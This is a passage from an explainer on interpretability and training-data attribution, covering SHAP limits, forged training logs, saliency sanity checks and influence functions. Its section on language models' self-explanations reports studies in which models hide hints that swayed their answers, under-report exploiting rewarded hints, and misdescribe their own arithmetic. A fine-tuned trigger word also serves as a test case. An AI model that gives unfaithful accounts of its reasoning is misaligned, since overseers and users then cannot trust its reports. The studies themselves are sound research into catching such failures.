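Their own experiments show that a poor choice of distance can produce impossible counterfactuals. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. With a plain distance, the answers included earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. After they rescaled the features, the program proposed changes to the exam score instead. For the two Black students, it also proposed changing their race to white, which is evidence that the model used race. It left race unchanged for the three white students, although the model was the same. A counterfactual that does not mention race is therefore no evidence that race was irrelevant.

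Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual, which is a clear advantage over attributions. If the bank enters £45,000 and the model still rejects the application, the explanation is false. Counterfactuals also give the kind of information that the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. But a counterfactual holds only if everything else stays the same, including the model. If an applicant returns two years later with a higher salary, the bank may be using a new model.

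### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that attributions from SHAP and similar methods cannot safely be read as counterfactuals, though many people read them that way. A positive value for income does not guarantee that a higher income would raise the score, and a value of zero does not guarantee that income made no difference.

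The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, such as the background dataset:

Σ Φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method's attribution for each feature depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

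The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any given way near the input and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be a single person who earns £60,000. Suppose the model gives her a 70% chance of approval and an applicant on £30,000 a 40% chance. Completeness then fixes the attribution at 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, however the chance of approval varies between those incomes. It might rise steadily with income, or it might fall just above £30,000 before rising. The attribution is the same in both cases, but a £2,000 raise would help the applicant in the first and hurt her in the second. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features.

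Bilodeau and colleagues express the general result in terms of a test. A user looks at the attribution and decides whether the model has some property, such as a score that rises with income. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's guaranteed rates of correct answers when the property is absent and when it is present. (Which of the two is which makes no difference here.) The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

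A coin toss already reaches this limit, scoring 0.5 on each. The result covers two common uses of attributions: telling people how to change a decision, and checking whether a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The paper also cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the values could not establish this conclusion, though it may still be correct.

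The guarantee fails in the worst case, but SHAP may still work well on the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this possibility by studying a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the model's slope between a quarter and half of the time. How often this happens with real models has to be measured experimentally.

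Several things remain possible:

- If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly.
- For extremely small changes, the gradient (the model's slope at the input) gives the right answer.
- A user who knows more about the model, for instance that its score never falls as income rises, can rule out the misleading versions.
- Anyone who can run the model often enough can simply test the change they care about.

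Testing can require many runs when the question is broad. In the paper's example, an analyst wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a 5% change in the 10 pixels of a watermark. If the model's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity over 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The bank's applicant has a narrow question, which a handful of runs would answer.

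*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also finds that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. A bank might therefore do better to report the combined effect of income and job title than to divide it between them.

Attributions can also mislead people about the world while being right about the model. For example, a sensor's reading might be a patient's blood sugar plus an error equal to the room temperature. A good model subtracts the temperature from the reading, so temperature gets a large attribution even though it has no association with the patient's blood sugar. A doctor who took that attribution as a finding about patients could wrongly conclude that room temperature affects blood sugar. Statisticians call such an input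 a suppressor variable, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give importance to suppressors.

### Why a model does not identify its data

Fitting a line by least squares to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives y = 2x. Fitting one to (3, 6) and (5, 10) gives the same line. As with the one-parameter loan model, different datasets produce the same result, although here the datasets share no points. Any method that works from the model alone must give the same explanation in both cases, so the explanation cannot identify which dataset the model came from.

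If training on datasets D and D′ gives the same model f, then an explanation E(f, x) of the model's output for an input x is the same whichever dataset was used. This holds for any explanation method E, including LIME, counterfactuals, attempts to read the internal workings of a neural network, and methods that nobody has invented yet.

A model still carries some information about its data. For example, the line y = 2x rules out the dataset (1, 5) and (2, 7), which would have given y = 2x + 3. An explanation can also give good reason to suspect a problem with the data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup messages, and it was right 94% of the time on messages it had not seen. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. This was because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training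 messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation identified the suspicious words, but the researchers needed the dataset to get these counts. Without it, they would have been left with several theories about why the model relied on those words.

### The objection from memorisation

Large models memorise some of their training data, and researchers have reconstructed recognisable training images from the parameters of small networks. Both findings seem to contradict the argument, because a neural network can store far more than a line with two parameters. Whether they do depends on how much a model would have to retain before its parameters determined its data.

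One answer comes from counting. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, study equations that hold for certain networks after very long training. Each parameter supplies one equation, and each training example adds as many unknowns as it has dimensions, plus one for its weight. With fewer equations than unknowns, recovery is impossible in general. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) finds a similar threshold in experiments, where reconstruction begins to succeed once the number of parameters reaches about the number of examples times their dimension. Language models are usually far below it, since they have far fewer parameters than training tokens. (The threshold comes mostly from small image models, so the comparison is rough.)

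Even with enough equations, it may not be possible to recover the training examples. Shen and colleagues prove that in a two-layer network without non-linear units, the parameters determine only a weighted sum of the training examples. Many sets of examples have the same sum, which is the same difficulty as with the two lines. If each unit squares its input, the parameters still determine only a table of weighted products. With cubes or higher powers, however, the parameters can almost always determine individual examples exactly, so the argument from y = 2x does not extend to every model.

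This requires the examples to be independent of one another and all of the same length, and the network to be very wide. By Shen and colleagues' formula, a network with cubic units would need at least 307,720 of them for small images of 784 pixels. Even then, the parameters reveal only the examples on the margin, the ones closest to the boundary between the two classes. The other examples have a weight of zero in the equations, so a developer could have trained on a million more images well inside the boundary without changing the reconstruction.

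More common networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) shows how to construct false training sets for these networks that satisfy the same equations. One can split an example into two that lie on opposite sides of it, or merge two similar examples into a point between them. If the true examples don't span every dimension of the input space, there are infinitely many false sets, some of them arbitrarily far from the true one. The attacks that recovered real images worked because the attackers combined the model with prior knowledge of the data, such as the range of pixel values.

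The objection therefore narrows the argument but does not defeat it. A model can reveal some of its training examples, and when a chatbot recites a long passage, that is good evidence that the passage, or a copy of it, was in the data. But a few recovered examples do not show what else the developer used. A novelist might learn in this way that a model was trained on her book, but she could not use the same method to confirm that her book was left out.

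### The objection from background data

SHAP can give different explanations for identical models. For a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the background average. For y = 2x at x = 4, using the first dataset above (x = 1 and 2) as the background gives an average of 1.5 and an attribution of 2 × (4 − 1.5) = 5. Using the second dataset (x = 3 and 5) gives an average of 4 and an attribution of 0, so the attributions seem to distinguish the two datasets.

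But the difference comes from the background the analyst supplied. Bilodeau and colleagues describe SHAP's baseline as encoding the distribution of the training data, which is a common choice, but SHAP cannot check that the background is the training data. An analyst could use last year's applicants, or a hundred invented ones, and get equally precise numbers. A reader who knew the attribution, the weight and the input could calculate the background average (4 − 5 ÷ 2 = 1.5), but that would only be the average of whatever data the analyst had picked. Choosing the background also gives a bank some room to manipulate an explanation, because comparing an applicant with people on similar incomes would make her income look unimportant.

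### Forged training records

A developer might offer its training log as stronger evidence than the model itself. The log records the parameters at each step and the batch of examples used to compute the next parameters, so an auditor can repeat the steps and compare the results. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked whether such a log could prove that a developer had not used a particular example. They were concerned with people who withdraw consent for the use of their data, and with developers who claim to have removed that data's effect from a model.

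They concluded that it could not, because a developer can forge the log. To do so, the developer keeps every set of parameters in the log but replaces the training examples with ones from another dataset, chosen so that each step still produces the next logged parameters to within a small tolerance. Auditors have to allow some tolerance because computers differ in how they round numbers. For example, suppose the model y = wx is trained on squared error, starting at w = 0. The gradient for a single example is then −2xy, which is −4 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the developer could log either point and the next value of w would be identical. Thudi and colleagues prove that close substitutes exist under realistic assumptions for the usual method of training on small batches. In their view, a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed, and outsiders must be able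 to check that procedure.

Later work suggests that forgeries are easier to catch than this implies. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the rounding differences between repeated runs and found that the errors in existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor with the log could detect them. They also suspect that finding an exact forgery from valid data, such as images with allowed pixel values, may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that substitutes for a given example are rare. Under mild conditions, as the tolerance ε shrinks, their share of the space of possible data shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends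 on the model. With d = 100 and r = 2, the exponent is 49. A forger would need very unusual data, which statistical tests might flag.

These findings are encouraging for audits, but they don't help anyone who has only the model. The auditor needs the full log, including the data. Suliman and colleagues' check also assumes that training started from random parameters. If a developer started from another company's trained model, an accurate log of the developer's own training would leave out everything the other company had used.

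### Tracing an output to training examples

Someone who has the training data can ask which examples led the model to a particular output, a question that LIME and SHAP do not address. For the chatbot's wrong medical answer, the candidates included an outdated textbook and a forum post. Training-data attribution estimates how the answer would have changed if each had been left out of the training data.

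The most direct definition is leave-one-out. Train the model on all the data, train it again without example z, and compare:

effect of removing z = output after training without z − output after training with z.

Measuring each training example's effect by retraining the model without it is impractical for large models, because every example requires a full retraining. This method can also miss the cause of an output. If a chatbot learned a false claim from 100 web pages, removing any one page might change nothing, so the measured effect of each page would be about zero even though together they were the only source.

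Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. Let L(z, θ) be the error on example z with parameters θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average error over n examples. Now add a small extra weight ε to the error on z. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.

The gradient ∇L is the list of the rates ∂L/∂θ for all the parameters. The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. This brings in the Hessian, H, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error and measures how sharply the error curves around the minimum:

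H × (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Removing z means taking away its original weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n and

change in θ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Multiplying this by the gradient of an output with respect to the parameters gives the estimated change in that output.

The approximation can be checked on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Their mean is 4, which is also the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − z)². Removing 10 lowers the mean to 2, so the true change is −2. In the approximation, the gradient for z = 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, the Hessian is 1 and n is 4, which gives −6 ÷ 4 = −1.5. This estimate has the right sign but is too small in magnitude, because the approximation treats removing a quarter of the data as a tiny change. The exact calculation divides −6 by 3, the count of remaining numbers. With a million numbers, the two results would be almost the same.

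With neural networks, however, developers usually stop training before the error reaches a minimum, there are many minima, and the Hessian may have no inverse. Analysts typically add a small constant to its diagonal so that they can invert it. The result is then closer to the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model than to that of training one from scratch.

### Reaching large models

The Hessian also has one row and one column for every parameter, so for an 8-billion-parameter model it would have 64 billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Three well-known methods avoid this problem in different ways.

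EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the influence formula but approximates the Hessian. It treats each layer of the network separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with a combination of two much smaller matrices, one for the signals that enter the layer and one for the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million. A correction then adjusts the estimated curvature in each direction. The analyst still has to compute a gradient for every training example of interest, so searches usually cover a preselected part of the data.

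TracIn drops the Hessian and follows the training run instead. Each time the developer trains on z, the parameters move, and the error on a test case z′ changes slightly. TracIn adds up these changes over saved copies of the model:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η × ∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(z′, θ),

where η is the step size and θ takes the value stored in each copy. Suppose θ is 0 at some point while a program is estimating the mean, the step size is 0.1, and the program trains on the number 10. The gradients are −10 for the training example and −8 for a test value of 8, so TracIn predicts that the error on the test value will fall by 0.1 × 80 = 8. The actual fall is from 32 to 24.5, or 7.5. TracIn is simple and fairly cheap, but because it ignores curvature it can give too much credit to examples whose gradients are merely large.

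TRAK (tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel) compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves the gradients' lengths and the angles between them. TRAK then treats the network as a linear model with the compressed gradients as inputs, for which the curvature matrix is small enough to invert. Because the result for one network can be noisy, TRAK averages the results from several networks, often trained on different random subsets of the data.

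| Method | What replaces full retraining | What the analyst must have |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Nothing | All the training data and the means to retrain |
| EK-FAC | A compact approximation of the Hessian | The parameters, the candidate training examples, and a sample of the data to estimate curvature |
| TracIn | A sum over stages of training | Saved copies of the model, the step sizes, and the candidate training examples |
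| TRAK | A linear model of compressed gradients | The training data, and usually several trained models |

Every method in the table can rank the training examples that the analyst supplies, but it cannot produce one that the analyst doesn't have. If a developer leaves a pirated library out of the files it gives an auditor, the library will not appear in the ranking, and some other text will come first.

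The influence formula also doesn't show whether an example was in the training data. In the calculation for 1, 2, 3 and 10, setting z = 7 gives an estimated removal effect of (4 − 7) ÷ 4 = −0.75. This result looks as meaningful as the −1.5 for 10, but 7 was never in the set. An author who got a high score for her novel from such a method would know only that the novel's gradient resembled the output's gradient. She would need to know that the developer had trained on the novel before she could interpret the score as its effect on the model.

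## Experiments that test explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually caused the model's output. Nobody can look up the true cause in a neural network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the model, the input or the training data, then check whether the explanation changes too or correctly predicts the result.

### Saliency maps from scrambled models

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. If a map outlines the bird in a photograph labelled "bird", the outline might come from the photograph and have little to do with the model, even though it looks convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether maps depend on the model. In one, they replaced a network's trained parameters with random values, layer by layer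 from the output downwards, and compared the maps from before and after. In the other, they trained a new network on data with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those examples right, which it could do only by memorising them. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. A developer could not use such maps to find a fault in the network, because a broken network would produce nearly the same ones. Plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so they passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result: the signs of its attributions lost any relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the shape of the bird was still visible. The researchers also ran an edge detector,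 which uses no trained model, and its output looked much like the maps from the methods that failed.

Later work found that the parameter test can pass poor explanations and fail good ones. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on those images, so the paper concludes that the result depends on the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that uninformative maps can easily get high scores. It also shows that strong signals from the lower layers tend to survive when the upper layers are random, so even a good explanation should stay partly the same. A failure is still a reason to distrust a method on the task at hand, but the scores are a poor basis for ranking methods.

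### Different methods, different reasons

Suppose one method lists income, debts and age as the main reasons for a refusal, in that order, and another lists debts, income and job. The lists share two of their top three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Their rank agreement is zero because that measure counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) used these and four similar measures to compare six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

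For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP mostly agreed about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But Krishna and colleagues found a pixel-by-pixel correlation of only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Methods tended to disagree more when the model was more complex or had more features.

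Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while Shapley values divide up the whole score. The disagreement matters when someone presents either as "the reason". One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. A bank with both explanations could give the applicant whichever was harder to contest.

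To find out which explanation method is right, researchers need a model whose workings they already know. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks of this kind by hand in *XAI-Units*. When the network only added up weighted inputs, every method recovered the contributions almost exactly. Results were worse when one input could cancel another, as when a patient's normal temperature is less reassuring because she has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In that case, the mean squared error was 0.055 for a method that samples Shapley values directly and 0.470 for KernelSHAP, a common shortcut that fits a linear formula.

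Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to give one fixed reply whenever a certain trigger word appeared. An ideal attribution would put all the weight on that word. In the version of the model that obeyed the trigger most reliably, the methods put these shares of the attribution on it:

| Method | Share on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Deleting each word in turn | 100% |
| Sampling Shapley values | 67% |
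| LIME | 37% |
| KernelSHAP | 14% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4% |

In a second version, which responded to the trigger less reliably but had kept more of its general ability, no method put more than 8% on the trigger. This might be due to the methods or to the less predictable model. Errors can also come from software. A widely used implementation of one method, DeepLIFT, had an error of 62.9 on one of the handmade networks. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues applied the method as its inventors had described.

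### When the tests disagree

Researchers can't build a real credit model or chatbot by hand, so they need a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. The usual test removes features in order of their claimed importance and measures how quickly the model's score falls. But a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, such as black, a blur or random noise, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice can strongly affect which explanation method scores best. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods on 20 measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. For four of the methods, only about 27% of cases showed significantly more agreement among the measures than random rankings would.

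Some of this conflict would remain even if every measurement were perfect. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. To compare two of the tests, suppose a model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 90%, and one explanation cites her income while another cites a missed payment.

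| What the model sees | Estimated risk if the item is her income | Estimated risk if the item is the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cited item | 50% | 30% |
| Everything except the cited item | 80% | 60% |

The sufficiency test keeps only the cited item and measures how close the estimate stays to 90%, so an explanation that cites income scores better. The comprehensiveness test removes the cited item and measures how far the estimate falls, so an explanation that cites the missed payment scores better. Neither test is wrong, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" leaves such choices open, so they must be settled by how the explanation will be used. They apply this argument to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, and examine one bank's proposal to choose the stated reasons by their average Shapley contribution. The legal setting justifies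 some of the choices in that procedure but leaves others open. An auditor who reports that a bank's explanations are "faithful" should therefore say which test the bank passed and why that test suits the applicants.

### What language models write about their own answers

A chatbot can also explain itself in ordinary language, which many people will find easier to use than a list of weights. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether such explanations mention what influenced the answer. In one experiment, they showed models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on a new question, and their step-by-step reasoning gave other reasons for that choice without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 tasks, such biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

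Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of them by planting hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. It counted only the cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When Anthropic trained models in a setting that rewarded them for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

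Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (a later DeepSeek model). Models acknowledged hints about cheating, such as a leaked answer key, more often (79.4%) than a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%). Model size made little difference.

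The percentages depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, nearly twice its earlier figure, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. Even on the same responses, the average was 69.7% with one automatic judge and 82.6% with another procedure. The rise from 25% or 39% to Young's figures therefore does not establish progress between 2025 and 2026.

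A more robust result is that models acknowledged the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. By a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A user who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint, even when the model had mentioned it in its reasoning.

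A model could get a perfect score on these tests by mentioning every hint, whether or not it affected the answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, therefore counted false acknowledgements as well as omissions. They gave models a question and a user's suggested answer, then asked the models to state what they had relied on. They classed the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it and gave the same answer in at most one of four attempts without it. Nine of eleven leading models acknowledged influential suggestions 1–31% of the time. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of them, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

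Zhou and colleagues combined the two kinds of error into a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it correctly leaves out. Guessing scores 0.50. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and wrongly credited 23% of the non-influential ones, for a score of (0.55 + 0.77) ÷ 2 = 0.66, and none of the eleven models scored higher. This matters to a patient who tells a chatbot that her chest pain is probably heartburn. If the chatbot agrees, she cannot tell whether it reached that conclusion independently or repeated hers.

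Training can improve these statements. Zhou and colleagues reran questions to find which of a model's own answers depended on the suggestion, then trained the model to state this correctly. The balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Training the same model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning gave a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning but still only 0.50 in the answer. Even the better method left errors in about one response in six. It also hardly helped when the suggested answer was in the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a chatbot that users usually cannot see.

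### Explanations that predict

Other experiments give a more favourable picture, because they test whether an explanation is informative overall. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, for instance about whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then had to predict the answer for a similar patient, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

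gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 84% with one, the gain is 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 20%.

Gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information about its behaviour. To test whether any plausible text would have done as well, Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is modest evidence that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

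But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The gain was lowest on such moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on predicting diabetes, at 43%. Mayne and colleagues note that a good average does not provide the assurance that safety-critical uses may need. Their main tests also cover short classification tasks, not open-ended conversations.

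These findings are compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can describe most of what a model tends to do and still omit the one influence that decided a particular answer. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models to name the three most important factors in their decisions. When the models recommended advisors, the factors they cited most often closely matched those with the most measured influence. But when they screened prompts for risk, the risk category they cited most often was not the most influential one. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a set of claims to test.

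Some explanations are easy to test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models for the smallest edit to a text that would change their own classification of it, then had each model classify the edited text. Larger models were much more likely to propose an edit that changed the classification.

### Looking inside the network

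Circuit tracing tries to explain a model's output by examining its internal computation, without relying on what the model writes about itself. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first trained a partial copy of the model built from features, components that each respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. They then drew a graph of which features activated which others on the way to an output. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

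A graph like this is a hypothesis, and the researchers tested it by intervening in the model. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a case where the model's explanation of its own work was wrong. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

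The method explains only part of what a model does. The researchers reported that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the copy of a smaller model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. The graphs include error terms for whatever the copy fails to reproduce. They also take the model's attention (how much it draws on each earlier token) as given. The Sacramento result is therefore good evidence that the Texas features mattered, but it does not show that the graph contained everything that affected the answer.

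Attribution scores can fail the same kind of test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 internal features, then strengthened or weakened each feature and measured the effect. The scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and did not reliably predict its direction.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict its behaviour. The researchers collected odd behaviours from real conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which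 suggests that the original names had caused the error.

An AI agent then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading internal activity than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but rarely any connection between them. One tool describes internal activity in words, and its descriptions explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

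The tools may still be useful for other purposes. In earlier studies, they helped uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded interventions like the Sacramento test, because these would come close to running the experiment that the agent was meant to predict. But editing the prompt and running it again is a more dependable way to find out why a model gave a certain answer, and a full investigation of this kind cost about $1–2.

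### Retraining without the examples

To test an explanation in terms of training data, researchers remove some of the data, retrain the model and see whether the output changes as predicted. Removing a single example usually has too small an effect to measure, so the standard test removes many at once. Its result is the linear datamodeling score, which *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) sets out as follows:

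1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing the same share of it, such as half.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record the output of interest, for instance the probability of a certain answer.
3. Predict each result by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, and average it over many outputs.

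Suppose an attribution method gives four documents A, B, C and D scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. For models trained on AB, AC, BD and CD, the predictions are 5, 4, 2 and 1. If the retrained models give the answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, the method has the middle two in the wrong order. The rank correlation is

1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.8,

where n is the number of subsets and d is the difference between a subset's predicted and actual rank.

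Random variation in training makes an attribution method look worse than it is. Two models trained on identical data differ slightly, for example because the data came in a different order, and no attribution method could predict that difference. If this noise accounts for half the variation in the results, even a perfect method's predictions would have an ordinary correlation with them of only about √0.5 = 0.71. Researchers can train several models on each subset and average the results, which takes a lot of computation, or estimate the noise and correct for it, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* does.

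The score also assumes that the effects of examples add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a counterexample with four groups of training data. The model succeeds only if its training includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. All four groups play the same role, so a method that treats them alike gives them equal scores and predicts the same result for every pair. But the model fails with groups 1 and 2 alone or groups 3 and 4 alone, and succeeds with the other four pairs. A chatbot might similarly need one source for a drug's name and another for its dangers, and a ranking of single documents would not show that it needs both.

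### From influence functions to MAGIC

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the EK-FAC approximation to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the most influential passages tended to share ideas with the output, while in smaller ones they were more likely to share only words. Surprisingly, a passage's estimated influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. Repeatedly retraining a 52-billion-parameter model was not feasible, so the researchers checked the approximation on much smaller networks, comparing it with the calculated effect of adjusting a finished model. Their findings about the large models are therefore plausible descriptions of what the method detects, but there is no direct proof that removing those passages would have changed the outputs.

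Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned language models on data where they knew which examples caused a behaviour, and influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, training that had not converged, and the weak relationship between changes in a model's parameters and changes in its behaviour.

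MAGIC, a method that Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, suggests that much of the error in earlier methods' predictions comes from their approximations. It calculates how an output would change with the weight of each training example by working backwards through every step of the training run, without assuming that training reached a minimum. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a small share of the data and retrained, the results matched MAGIC's predictions almost perfectly, while earlier methods' predictions correlated much less well with the results. MAGIC needs a long calculation for each output. It also requires the same random choices in every run, so each prediction is about one particular training run. Their tests included fine-tuning a model with about 2 billion parameters, which is much less demanding than pre-training a commercial chatbot.

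Work in 2026 has tried to make attribution useful on larger language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant documents and distracting text both reduce accuracy. Scoring individual tokens and combining only each document's highest scores works better than using the document's average. Redundancy also makes leave-one-out fail when 100 web pages make the same false claim.

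Full retraining remains too expensive to use routinely on large models, so researchers also judge attribution by its usefulness. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) lists tests such as tracing facts, detecting made-up answers and choosing good training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the standard should be how useful attribution is for decisions about pre-training. That standard suits a developer who wants a better model, but not an author who wants to know whether her novel led to a certain output. As the paper itself recognizes, data that would improve a future model may not be the data that caused an existing model's answer.

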